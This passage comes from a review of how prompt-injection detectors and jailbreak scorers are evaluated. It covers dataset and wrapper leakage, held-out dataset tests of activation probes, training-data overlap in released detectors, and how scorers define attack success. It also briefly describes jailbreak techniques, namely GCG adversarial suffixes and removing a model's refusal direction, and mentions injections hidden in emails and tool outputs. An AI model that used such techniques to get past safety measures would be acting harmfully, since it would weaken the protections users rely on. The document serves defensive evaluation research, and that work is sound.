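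Recall for the whole corpus also depends on how many wrapped attacks the team chose to make. CASCADE catches about 98% of wrapped attacks and 86% of unwrapped ones, and the published figure is a weighted average of the two. Doubling the number of wrapped attacks would have raised the published figure to about 96% with the same detector.

Text in a working MCP application does arrive inside tool calls, but attacks and harmless texts would arrive in the same kind of call, so the framing would not show which was which. Some of the harmless texts in the corpus, however, are general questions unrelated to tools, and CASCADE might raise fewer false alarms on the harmless messages that an MCP application actually receives. The 21.13% is therefore a weak forecast of the false alarm rate in use, although it's a better guide than a figure that the wrappers lowered.

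Some of the labels are also wrong. The team inspected eight of the embedding layer's false alarms. One text labelled harmless was a request for software to hijack a vehicle's controls, followed by the kind of character string that automated jailbreaks use, so CASCADE was right to flag it. Another was a request for sexually explicit fiction, which may break a content policy but isn't a prompt injection. Correcting such labels would lower the false-positive rate, but eight texts are too few to tell by how much. Nobody independently relabelled the corpus, so some texts may be wrongly labelled as attacks too.

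Even the recall of 85.84% is probably somewhat too high. The team had the whole corpus available while developing CASCADE, and its records give two accounts of how it chose the referral threshold. In one, the team tuned the threshold on 500 entries from the same corpus. In neither did it use data kept out of development. Testing on the unwrapped texts removes the help that the wrappers gave, but it can't show how CASCADE would perform on attacks its developers had never seen.

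### Reference examples that appear in the test

CASCADE had a second advantage, because 73% of its reference examples also appear in the corpus, where they account for 609 records. When the team deleted those records and recalculated, recall rose slightly, from 94.77% to 94.94%, and the false-positive rate fell from 11.70% to 9.94%. An earlier revision of the paper concluded that the overlap did not inflate the overall figures.

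But among unwrapped attacks, recall was nine percentage points higher on texts that were also reference examples. The deletion check missed this gap because deleting records also changed the mix of texts. The published rates imply that about 336 of the 609 deleted records were attacks and that CASCADE had caught about 93% of them. That is well above its 83% recall on unwrapped attacks it had not stored, but slightly below its average across all attacks, many of which were wrapped and easy to catch. Deleting the records therefore raised the average slightly. The deleted harmless records fit the same explanation. CASCADE had flagged about 20% of them, close to its rate for unwrapped harmless texts and far above its rate for wrapped ones. In effect, the check removed memorised texts and hard texts together, and their effects on the average nearly cancelled.

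Memorisation may not explain the whole gap, because the developers chose the reference examples and may have chosen typical attacks that CASCADE would have caught anyway. A direct test would be to remove each shared text from the reference set in turn and rerun CASCADE on it.

Even if it does, the effect on the average is modest. Leaving out the shared texts lowers recall on unwrapped attacks by 2.7 points, from 85.84% to 83.18%, compared with the 8.9 points associated with the wrappers. Together, the two adjustments lower the published recall by 11.6 points.

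### Claims the developers withdrew

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş reached these results over several versions of the paper. The first reported a recall of 61.05% for the complete system, but when they reran the code, they found that this figure was for the rule engine alone. They had also described CASCADE's false-positive rate of about 6% as a great improvement on another team's defence, for which they quoted 91% to 97%. Those numbers came from an early version of the other team's paper, which had mislabelled a different quantity as the false-positive rate. The corrected version gives a false-positive rate of 3% to 10%.

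CASCADE's developers have since withdrawn every claim that it is better than other systems, because they had never run another system on their corpus. The next revision suggested that the wrappers might carry a signal, but left the test for later work. The wrapper-only rule and the paired comparison came in October 2026. Few developers publish this much evidence against their own results. The audit was possible largely because CASCADE's developers had kept its decision on every record.

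### Position and length as giveaways

Test items can reveal their labels even without fixed wording. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) studied probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. Their data came from AgentDojo, a simulation in which AI agents handle banking, office work, Slack messages and travel bookings. In the standard test, a probe must distinguish the moments just after an agent has read an injection from other moments in the same attacked conversations.

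In AgentDojo, injections arrive at predictable points and usually make a tool's output longer. Kale and Vishwanath built a baseline from seven numbers, four describing position in the conversation and three describing text lengths. The baseline used none of the conversation's words, yet its AUC was 0.91 to 0.98, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for the probes.

They then compared each attack with a "clean twin", the same moment in the same task without the injection. The seven-number baseline fell to between 0.65 and 0.75. At the default threshold, probes trained in the standard way flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins in applications they had seen during training. The probes also flagged 98% of harmless notices formatted like an attack.

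Kale and Vishwanath next added clean twins and harmless look-alikes to the training data. The share of twins that the probes flagged fell to 17%, and the share of look-alikes fell to 11%, while the probes still caught nearly all attacks. The standard test could not show this improvement because the old probes already had an AUC of almost 1 on it. The new training data helped less in applications that were absent from training. False alarms stayed low there, but at the default threshold the new probes caught only 58% of attacks written as plain text, compared with 95% for the old ones. Some of the old probes' recall had come from flagging almost anything that looked like an instruction.

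Defences built into the language model can learn similar cues. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) put two harmless exam questions in each prompt. A Llama 3 model trained with StruQ, a defence against prompt injection, refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. Without the defence, the model refused 4% of the second questions. Injections usually come late in a prompt in the training data, and the model had apparently learned to treat late text as a sign of an injection.

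In another experiment, Li and colleagues inserted words common in attacks, such as "sudo", into harmless prompts. These words raised wrongful refusals by up to 50%, while random technical terms of similar length, inserted as a control, did not. Neutral wrappers could serve as the control in a test like CASCADE's, separating the effect of a wrapper's wording from the effect of adding any text at all.

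### Running a wrapper-only baseline

Researchers were testing datasets with models that see only part of the input before these detectors existed. In natural language inference, a system reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) showed that a simple word-based classifier could correctly label a large share of test items from the second sentence alone, because the people paid to write those sentences had left patterns in them. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten datasets and recommended that future dataset reports include one.

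Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş recommend the equivalent for attack corpora, a wrapper-only baseline. It needs no language model and takes little time:

1. List the templates that produced the test records. If nobody kept them, search for openings and endings that many records share.
2. Count the malicious and harmless records for each wrapper.
3. Give every record the more common label for its wrapper, and treat records without a wrapper as harmless. If there are many wrappers, choose the labels on one half of the corpus and score the rule on the other half.
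4. Report the rule's recall and false-positive rate beside the detector's, on the same records.
5. If the rule does better than chance, run the detector on the same texts without wrappers and report those results too.

In a well-built corpus, every wrapper would have the same ratio of malicious to harmless texts. The rule's recall would then equal its false-positive rate, as it would with random guessing. The simplest way to achieve this is to put every text in every wrapper.

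A poor score for the baseline rules out only the cue it tests for. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026), which examines tests built from court records, scanned the first 1,500 characters of each document for the name of a possible answer. On one task the scan was right 96% of the time, compared with 50% for always choosing the most common answer. On another the scan did no better than always choosing the most common answer, yet language models still did well. The models may have understood the documents or found an easier cue that the scan didn't look for. Attack corpora need separate checks for length, position and the style of a source dataset.

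Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also propose keeping all copies and variants of a source text together in either the development data or the test data. This would deal with repeated contents but not with the wrappers. They recommend reporting recall separately for original, wrapped and synthetic records. In their own corpus, recall was 86.2%, 97.0% and 99.9% respectively, which was the first sign that something other than the attacks was driving the score.

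## Eighteen datasets, each held out in turn

Even without wrappers, a detector can infer labels in public collections of attacks, because each collection has its own subjects, lengths and layout. Messages from the Enron archive look like office emails, and prompts from a password-guessing game nearly all ask for a password. Developers often train and test a detector on different items from the same mixture of collections, so it can score well by recognising where a text came from. Fomin measured how much this raises the score by holding whole datasets out of training, and then whole categories of attack.

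### A linear probe

Like Kale and Vishwanath, Fomin used probes that read a language model's activations, in this case linear ones. As the model processes a text, each layer represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, the activations. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score:

score = σ(w1 × h1 + w2 × h2 + … + b)

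Here h1, h2 and so on are activations, w1, w2 and so on are weights, b is a constant, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights and the constant but doesn't change the language model. In the main experiment, Fomin used 4,096 activations taken at the end of the user's message from the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with about 8 billion parameters.

The benchmark's 18 public datasets contain about 105,000 texts in total, 47% of them malicious. The attacks include direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, injections hidden in outside content and attempts to extract a secret password. Fomin merged the smallest dataset into a larger one with the same password task, which leaves 17 for the held-out tests. Six of these contain only attacks, five contain only harmless texts, and six contain both.

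### Folds by item and folds by dataset

Ordinary cross-validation, here with five random parts or folds, tests the probe on texts that are new to it, but the probe has trained on many others from the same dataset. Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes that help. For dataset Di, the result is

LODO(i) = M(f(−i), Di),

where f(−i) is the probe trained on every dataset except Di, and M is a measure such as accuracy.

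Suppose a benchmark has four datasets of 100 texts each. A contains jailbreaks, B contains emails with hidden injections, C contains ordinary emails and D contains ordinary questions.

| Fold | Training texts | Test texts |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the five ordinary folds | about 80 from each dataset | about 20 from each dataset |
| A left out | all of B, C and D | all of A |
| B left out | all of A, C and D | all of B |
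| C left out | all of A, B and D | all of C |
| D left out | all of A, B and C | all of D |

In an ordinary fold, the probe trains on about 80 of A's jailbreaks and is tested on the other 20. When A is held out, the probe trains on none of them. When B is held out, every email in the training data is harmless, so the probe has no examples of emails that contain attacks to learn from.

A dataset with only one label has no AUC, so Fomin pooled the scores from all the held-out datasets to calculate one. The pooled scores come from 17 different probes, and a score of 0.3 may mean something different for each. The threshold with the best F1 score ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. Some of the loss in pooled AUC therefore probably comes from scores that shift up or down as a whole rather than from worse ranking within a dataset. Both problems would hurt an operator who uses one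 fixed threshold.

### How far the scores fell

On Llama-3.1-8B, leaving whole datasets out of training lowered the AUC from 0.996 to 0.912, so the probe ranked a random attack below a random harmless text 8.8% of the time instead of 0.4%. This drop did not appear on the official test sets that come with some of the datasets. The AUC there was 0.997, because the test texts come from the same sources as the training texts.

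Fomin repeated the comparison on three other models.

| Language model | AUC, ordinary folds | AUC, datasets left out | Published gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 points |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 points |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 points |

The two AUCs in the last row differ by 16.9 points, not 16.5, and rounding can't explain the discrepancy. More importantly, the four probes look equally good under ordinary cross-validation, but holding out each dataset in turn separates them clearly. The three added models' held-out figures may be slightly too high because Fomin chose each model's layer by its held-out accuracy.

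For six datasets with official test sets, Fomin also compared accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Dataset | Content | Official test set | Dataset left out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | jailbreaks and injections, half harmless | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 points |
| Mosscap | password extraction, all attacks | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 points |
| Qualifire | jailbreaks and role-play, 60% harmless | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 points |
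| Enron | office emails, all harmless | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 points |
| deepset | injections, 63% harmless | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 points |
| safeguard | injections, 70% harmless | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 points |

The two accuracies in each row come from different samples. For example, Mosscap's official test set has 27,728 texts, while the held-out result uses 10,114 other texts. This difference could shift a gap slightly in either direction, though hardly by 20 points. The deepset gap is too uncertain to interpret because its official test set has only 116 texts.

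Label quality may explain part of the largest gap. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets*, a review by the security company HiddenLayer, lists the jayavibhav dataset under "Use With Caution". If a dataset's labels have consistent quirks, a probe trained on it can learn them and score well on its test set. A probe trained on other datasets would lose points whenever it disagreed with the labels, even if the labels were wrong.

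The averages also hide large differences between models and between layers. InjecAgent is a set of attacks hidden in the replies of software tools. When it was left out of training, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of its attacks, and the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. On BIPIA, which hides instructions in emails, tables and code, the Llama probe's accuracy was 63.1% at the last layer and 7.4% at layer 19.

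At a strict threshold, the probe looks much weaker than an AUC of 0.912 suggests. With the false-positive rate set to 0.4% on the harmless datasets, it caught 45.8% of direct harmful requests and 20.5% of injections hidden in outside content. At a false-positive rate of 3.0%, it caught 63.9% of the direct requests and 60.4% of the injections.

### Datasets with only one label

When every text in a dataset has the same label, anything that identifies the dataset also identifies the label. LLMail, for instance, consists of 9,998 malicious emails, each with a subject line followed by a body. A probe could classify them correctly by this layout without learning what an attack is. Eleven of the 17 datasets allow this kind of shortcut.

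The shortcut fails when Enron is held out. All of Enron's emails are harmless, so every error is a false alarm. The false-positive rate was 0.8% on Enron's official test set and 17.4% when Enron was left out of training. Without Enron, most of the emails in the training data came from LLMail and BIPIA and contained attacks, so the probe had probably learned to associate the appearance of an email with an attack.

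One-label datasets explain only part of the gap, though. On five datasets with both labels, Fomin found an average accuracy gap of 12.5 points, ranging from 3.4 to 22.2. Fomin also gives a figure of 41.1 points with BIPIA included, but this cannot describe the main probe. That probe classified 63.1% of BIPIA correctly when the dataset was held out, so its accuracy there fell by at most 36.9 points, and its average gap over all six datasets could be no more than about 21.

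The average gap also depends on how many easy datasets the benchmark contains. The probe was 99.6% accurate on Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions, even when Dolly was held out of training. Adding more datasets like it would shrink the average gap without improving the probe.

### Recognising the dataset

Fomin trained a classifier to name the dataset a text came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing among 18 datasets. The classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the activations as 131,072 features, of which only about 47 are active at a time. On the raw activations that the main probe used, accuracy was 89.1%. The main probe therefore had access to information that identifies the dataset, although this alone doesn't prove that the probe used it.

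Fomin next looked for individual features whose usefulness depended on a single dataset. The measure is coefficient retention. If w(j) is the weight of feature j with all datasets in training, and w(j, −i) is its weight with dataset i left out, then

r(j) = the smallest value of w(j, −i) / w(j) over all datasets i.

A feature with a weight of 2.0 that falls to 1.8 without one dataset and to 0.06 without another has a retention of 0.03. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 (44%) on Gemma. The share on Llama would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with a cut-off of 0.7.

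Six of the 14 shortcuts on Llama were active much more often on attacks than on harmless texts, so a developer who checked only for that difference would have trusted them. But low retention doesn't always mean that a feature is spurious. Six of the 14 depended on Mosscap, the one large source of password-extraction attacks. A feature that recognised attempts to steal a password would lose most of its weight without Mosscap, even though it would be a good sign of an attack.

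When Fomin removed all 14 shortcuts, the AUC changed by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. *False Sense of Security*, by Wang, Wei and colleagues, provides more direct evidence. Their controlled experiments showed that probes for malicious inputs learn superficial patterns instead of harmfulness. It is still unknown how much of Fomin's 8.4-point gap such patterns explain.

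Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, six on Llama and the last on Gemma.

| Remedy | Change in overall held-out result |
|---|---|
| Train the probe so that a second classifier can't identify the dataset | +0.4 points |
| Delete the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 points |
| Give small datasets more weight, in inverse proportion to size | −1.0 points |
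| Give small datasets more weight, by the square root of size | −0.5 points |
| Give each attack category equal weight | −0.8 points |
| Balance malicious and harmless texts | 0.0 to −0.1 points |
| Set the 22 shortcut features to zero | +0.7 points |

None of the remedies came close to closing the gap. The second, deleting the directions that identify datasets, raised accuracy on LLMail by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4. Deleting 16 random directions changed almost nothing (−0.02 points on average), so the directions that identify datasets must also help to identify attacks, and a developer can't delete them without losing some of that information. Fomin did not tune the remedies exhaustively, so better settings may exist.

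### Holding out whole categories

A probe tested on AdvBench without having trained on it may still have trained on HarmBench, which contains the same kind of request. Fomin therefore also held out all the datasets in a category at once. This is the closest the study comes to removing a shared taxonomy, because it imitates a detector whose developers did not have that category on their list. Testing against a taxonomy written by someone else would be stricter.

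| Category | Datasets | One dataset left out | Whole category left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | AdvBench, HarmBench | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | WildJailbreak, Yanismiraoui | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Injections in outside content | BIPIA, InjecAgent, LLMail | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless texts | five datasets | 94.2% | 90.5% |

Overall accuracy fell by another 2.6 points and pooled AUC by another 2.8 points, to roughly 0.884. About three quarters of the total drop in AUC from ordinary cross-validation came from leaving out datasets, and one quarter came from leaving out the rest of the category. For most of this benchmark, then, the probe gained more from training on examples from the same dataset than from training on other examples of the same type of attack.

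Harmful requests are the exception. The probe missed more than half of them when AdvBench and HarmBench were both held out. Both datasets consist of plain requests, and Fomin found that they lie close together in the model's activations, with an average similarity of 0.625, compared with 0.550 for texts from different categories. When only one is held out, the probe can still learn from the other that a plain request can be malicious. When both are held out, most of the plain requests left in the training data come from harmless collections such as Dolly, so the probe would tend to classify such requests as harmless.

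Training on HarmBench probably helps the probe detect AdvBench attacks more than the reverse. With only the tested dataset held out, the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench. If recall on HarmBench stayed near 43% with both held out, recall on AdvBench must have fallen by about half, to roughly 46%. The 90.8% recall on AdvBench would then depend largely on having HarmBench in the training data.

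The test was weaker for jailbreaks, so the one-point fall there is less reassuring than it looks. Fomin lists only two datasets under jailbreaks, but jayavibhav and Qualifire, which are grouped separately as mixed datasets, also contain them. Unless Fomin removed those too, the probe still trained on thousands of texts, many of them jailbreaks. Harmful requests had no such obvious substitute. A category is held out only if nothing like it remains under another name, which is hard to guarantee when public datasets overlap in content.

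The small change for injections combines larger changes in opposite directions. Accuracy on LLMail rose by 9.9 points when BIPIA and InjecAgent were also removed from training. Since accuracy for the category fell by 0.7 points, the other two datasets must have lost about six or seven points on average. Fomin attributes the rise on LLMail to the removal of a confusing signal from BIPIA and InjecAgent. Their attacks sit inside tables, code and tool replies, so what the probe learned from them may have been a poor guide to LLMail's emails. Training on more attacks from the same category can therefore reduce a detector's accuracy on some of them.

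The false-positive rate also rose, from 5.8% to 9.5%, when Fomin left out all five harmless datasets together. The 5.8% figure may be too low, because an audit found that 10.5% of the texts, all of them harmless, had exact copies in another dataset. Leaving out one dataset doesn't remove copies of its texts from the others.

The figures in this comparison don't quite match Fomin's main results, which imply an accuracy of about 68% on injections with one dataset left out, not 62.3%. The comparison probably comes from a separate run, so differences of a point or two mean little, but a fall of 26.5 points is far too large to dismiss.

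All these numbers depend on which datasets Fomin chose. If two datasets were built the same way, as AdvBench and HarmBench were, leaving one out understates the loss a detector would show on truly new material. If a dataset is unlike anything an operator will meet, leaving it out may overstate the loss. All the attacks are fixed texts, so the results don't cover attackers who adapt to the detector.

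### Keeping near-duplicates together

Developers can keep related items in the same fold, a middle option between holding out single items and holding out whole datasets. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) ran five-fold cross-validation of their own detector twice on 12,111 texts from 16 public benchmarks. The first run assigned texts to folds individually. The second put two texts in the same fold if they were pieces of one longer prompt or near-duplicates, meaning they shared about 80% of their five-character sequences.

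The headline F1 score of 97.4%, at a false-positive rate of 1.0%, comes from the row-by-row run. Goehausen and Sousa define the difference between the two runs as an estimate of leakage but do not report it. Every prompt in this evaluation fitted into a single piece, so only near-duplicates could form groups. Even a difference of zero would be weak evidence of generalisation, because texts from one benchmark can share a subject and a style without sharing 80% of their character sequences.

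They also left out each benchmark in turn and charted the results as distances from the average. ILION-Bench, which has an unusual role-playing structure, fell far below the average. Its F1 score was low even in the row-by-row run, at 74.6%. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a later study of detectors, cites the evaluation for removing duplicates and leaving out datasets. Those steps were part of the supporting checks, not the run that produced the 97.4%.

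Two of the other checks can't detect this problem. First, Goehausen and Sousa shuffled the correct labels and confirmed that the detector's existing predictions then scored no better than chance. Any fixed set of predictions would do the same, whether or not training texts had leaked into the test. For the second check, they point out that scores in all five folds fell between 98.4% and 98.7%. Random folds from the same 16 benchmarks would also have similar scores if each fold benefited equally from familiar sources.

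### One training pool and three outside tests

Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains a new detector for every fold. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, used a simpler design that is closer to what a developer does when training a detector once and then releasing it. They trained several detectors on 694 texts from three sources, AdvBench, JailbreakBench and deepset. They then tested each detector on fresh texts from those sources and on three other datasets that they had not used for training or for choosing the threshold.

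The first outside set combines HarmBench with ordinary instructions. The second combines injections with NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks. The third is the Qualifire dataset. The table gives results for a simple model based on word frequencies and for two pretrained language models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, that Akinrele and Gowda fine-tuned as classifiers. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the malicious and harmless classes.

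| Test set | Word frequencies, macro-F1 | RoBERTa, macro-F1 | DeBERTa, macro-F1 | RoBERTa, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as training | 0.595 | 0.954 | 0.935 | 0.982 |
| HarmBench and ordinary instructions | 0.496 | 0.748 | 0.753 | 0.868 |
| Injections and NotInject | 0.808 | 0.636 | 0.731 | 0.834 |
| Qualifire | 0.673 | 0.643 | 0.637 | 0.840 |

RoBERTa's AUC fell by 11 to 15 points, which is within the range of Fomin's gaps even though the detectors and most of the data were different. Its recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 55% on the familiar sources to 44%, 11% and 10% on the outside sets. The 55% figure is rough, because each familiar test set had only 40 harmless texts, so a single false alarm would push the rate above 1%.

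The word-frequency model, the weakest of the three methods on familiar sources, did best on the second outside set. Much of its improvement came from the threshold, since its AUC rose only from 0.896 to 0.923. It may also have helped that the set's attacks all come from one dataset and its harmless texts all come from another.

Akinrele and Gowda then added a few indicators for typical attack phrases, such as instructions to override earlier ones. This helped slightly on familiar sources, but on the set with NotInject, recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 23% to 1% because the harmless prompts contained the same kind of wording. The indicators reflected the developers' idea of what an attack looks like, and the familiar test had no harmless texts that could show where that idea was wrong.

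HarmBench was new to these detectors, but their training data included AdvBench, which also contains plain harmful requests. By Fomin's distinction, HarmBench is therefore a held-out dataset from a familiar category. A detector trained without any plain harmful requests might have done considerably worse on it.

### A released detector and its training data

Operators usually choose among finished detectors and can't retrain them with a dataset left out, but they can sometimes check what a detector was trained on. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen released detectors on BIPIA and on tool outputs from AgentDojo and τ-bench, another simulation of AI agents. For each test, Liu set the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate.

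PIGuard, a detector from 2025, had the best result on BIPIA, catching 95.1% of injections, but it caught only 2.1% on AgentDojo. Another detector caught 82.2% of AgentDojo's attacks, so they are not unusually hard to detect. PIGuard's published training data contains 1,116 BIPIA texts, which explains much of the difference. An earlier comparison of nine open detectors concluded from BIPIA results that PIGuard detects hidden injections effectively.

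BIPIA splits its attacks into a training half and a test half to try to prevent this. Liu found no attack from the test half in PIGuard's training data, and the 95.1% comes from the test half alone. PIGuard scored 97.9% on both halves together, so removing the familiar attacks lowered the score by only 2.8 points. The two halves come from the same generator, and BIPIA inserts both into the same kinds of emails, tables and code. Holding out half the attacks therefore removed the repeated items, but the remaining attacks still came from the same source as the training half.

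PIGuard's training data also includes 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but as short prompts instead of text inside tool outputs. When Liu planted all 62 in τ-bench's tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing attacks from its training data and 55.8% of those containing the other nine. With so few attacks in the second group, the difference is too small to interpret, but the results show no sign that training on an attack's wording helped PIGuard detect it once the surrounding text had changed.

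The Horizon-Labs detector caught 82.2% of injections on AgentDojo, every injection on τ-bench, and 37.7% on BIPIA. Liu searched the agent-related part of the detector's training data and found no attacks from any of the benchmarks, but that data did contain injections planted in documents and tool responses.

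## Scorers with inherited definitions of harm

The detector tests so far used datasets with fixed labels that mark each text as an attack or as harmless. A language model's replies have no such labels, so the attack success rate depends on the scorer's definition of harm.

Researchers rarely write these definitions themselves. *What Counts as Attack Success?* traces the sources of the definitions used in the 76 papers it reviews, then applies its eight scorers to the same replies to measure how much the choice matters.

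### Where the definitions come from

In June 2025, the reviewers searched the main conferences on language processing, machine learning and human-computer interaction. They found 433 papers and kept 76, of which 66 report an attack success rate. A paper can combine several approaches, so some of the counts below overlap.

| Choice | Approach | Papers (of 76) |
|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy of risks | Reuse an existing one | 53 |
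| | Propose a new one | 4 |
| | Use none | 19 |
| Definition of harm | Adopt one from earlier work | 23 |
| | Leave it to the scoring model | 18 |
| | Write their own | 5 |
| | Give none | 23 |
| Scorer | Trained classifier | 39 |
| | Language model with a judge prompt | 35 |
| | Search for refusal phrases | 14 |
| | Human annotators | 13 |

A paper that relies on a classifier to define harm, most often Llama Guard, inherits the categories that the classifier's developers chose. Judge prompts, which instruct a language model to act as scorer, range from a one-line request for a harm rating to a long list of rules. The counts describe conference papers that call their work red teaming, so they may not hold for companies' internal tests.

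In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or reuse attack sets, and their answers help explain why inheritance is so common. One had reused a dataset from earlier papers so that the results could be compared fairly. Others had found few datasets to choose from. People also turn to automated scorers because there can be far too many chats to read. One red-teaming competition produced more than 2 million.

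These reasons are sensible, but some of the resulting practices build a shared source of harm definitions into the test. One interviewee used OpenAI Moderation, the company's tool for flagging harmful text, to pick out adversarial prompts, then kept only those whose replies Llama Guard classed as unsafe. An attack set made this way inherits both tools' definitions of harm. Another interviewee concentrated on illegal activities because fake news about celebrities seemed less severe. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that people rarely challenged a definition once a dataset contained it, with exceptions such as a researcher who removed 100 copyright requests from HarmBench because he disagreed with their labels.

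Fifteen of the 22 interviewees were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so the interviews provide little evidence about practice at large AI companies. The interviews also aren't fully independent of the review, because the same two researchers led both studies.

### Eight scorers on the same replies

The researchers ran two attacks on Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using all 520 requests in AdvBench. One attack, GCG, searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to the request. The other, refusal-direction ablation, removes the pattern in the model's activations that leads it to refuse. The attacks produced 2,080 replies, and every scorer judged the same set.

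Ruyuan Wan, the study's first author, labelled the 1,040 GCG replies by hand. Wan practised on 520 replies from an earlier run, wrote a rule, and finalised it before labelling the rest. For severe requests, such as those about weapons or hacking, a reply counts as a success if the model agrees and gives steps or content towards the goal, even if they wouldn't fully work. For milder requests, such as fake news, the reply must plausibly cause harm, so an obvious joke doesn't count. Under this rule, 48 replies were successes, 22 from Llama-2 and 26 from Llama-3.

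The table compares each scorer with these labels. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

| Scorer | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Labelled successes missed | Other replies added | Total counted | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – | 48 | – |
| Refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 | 68 | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 | 65 | 0.79 |
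| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 | 33 | 0.65 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 | 58 | 0.21 |
| Judge, 1–5 scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 | 48 | 0.65 |
| Judge, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 | 50 | 0.76 |
| Judge, 0–10 scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 | 65 | 0.71 |
| Judge, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 | 47 | 0.81 |

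Attack success ranges from 1.9% to 7.7% across the eight scorers, a fourfold difference but only 5.8 percentage points. All eight rejected 918 of the replies and accepted 10, so they disagreed only on the other 112, which contain 39 of the 48 labelled successes.

Accuracy is almost useless here because successes are so rare. OpenAI Moderation matches the human labels on 92.3% of replies, but a scorer that labelled every reply a failure would match on 95.4%. The total number of successes is no better as a check. The 1–5 judge counted 48, the same number as Wan, but a third of those it counted were the wrong replies.

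The researchers also tried a ninth scorer, a classifier for toxic language, but left it out of the comparison. It flagged 3 of the 1,040 replies and missed every reply labelled a success, because most successful replies gave harmful instructions in ordinary language.

### OpenAI Moderation and the missing category

OpenAI Moderation counted 58 successes, an attack success rate of 5.6%, against 4.6% by the human labels. Only 13 of the 58 were labelled successes. The other 45 were false positives, and the scorer missed 35 labelled successes. The two rates are close because these errors nearly cancelled.

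Many of the additions were refusals. OpenAI Moderation scores the reply without the request, and it can flag a reply for mentioning a bomb even when the model is refusing to help build one. Of the 34 replies it wrongly counted for Llama-3, 32 contained a standard refusal phrase, and most of those were responses to requests about bombs or other weapons.

The misses have a different cause. Twenty-three of the 35 were replies to requests for misinformation, a category that OpenAI Moderation lacks. *LionGuard 2* (2025), which maps several moderation tools' categories onto its own, lists sexual content, hate, violence, harassment and self-harm for OpenAI's tool.

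An attack set drawn only from OpenAI Moderation's categories would have excluded those 23 misses, because it would have contained no misinformation requests. At most 25 labelled successes would have remained. If all 25 did, including the 13 that the scorer caught, its recall on successful attacks would have been 52%, compared with 27% on the full set. This is an inference from the published counts, as the study used AdvBench throughout and did not vary the attack set's taxonomy.

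The restricted set would probably also have made the attack success rate less accurate. It would still include refusals to discuss bombs and weapons, and so most of the known false alarms, but not the misses that had offset them. The scorer could then count more than 50 successes where a person would count 25 or fewer. Sharing a taxonomy between the attack set and the scorer can therefore make the scorer look more accurate and the model under test look worse.

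ShieldGemma, a moderation classifier from Google, has a similar gap. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested it and three other dedicated classifiers on items from six public benchmarks. ShieldGemma's policy covers four types of harm, and the classifier missed 50.2% of the harmful items, including most of those from BeaverTails, whose taxonomy has 14 categories. A test limited to ShieldGemma's four types would not have revealed the misses outside them.

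Misses clustered in one subject don't always mean that the scorer lacks that category, though. The HarmBench classifier missed 14 of Llama-3's replies to misinformation requests, yet HarmBench has a misinformation category, with 65 of the benchmark's 400 requests (Zhang, 2026, *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*). The classifier requires an unambiguous instance of the requested behaviour, so it may have rejected some fake news as too weak or silly. Comparing category lists would not have revealed this problem.

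### Two scorers and two weaker models

The HarmBench classifier and OpenAI Moderation disagree about which model is easier to attack. The counts behind each rate follow from the published figures.

| Scorer | Model | Labelled successes found | Missed | Others added | Total counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | Llama-2 | 17 | 5 | 6 | 23 |
| HarmBench classifier | Llama-3 | 10 | 16 | 0 | 10 |
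| OpenAI Moderation | Llama-2 | 7 | 15 | 11 | 18 |
| OpenAI Moderation | Llama-3 | 6 | 20 | 34 | 40 |

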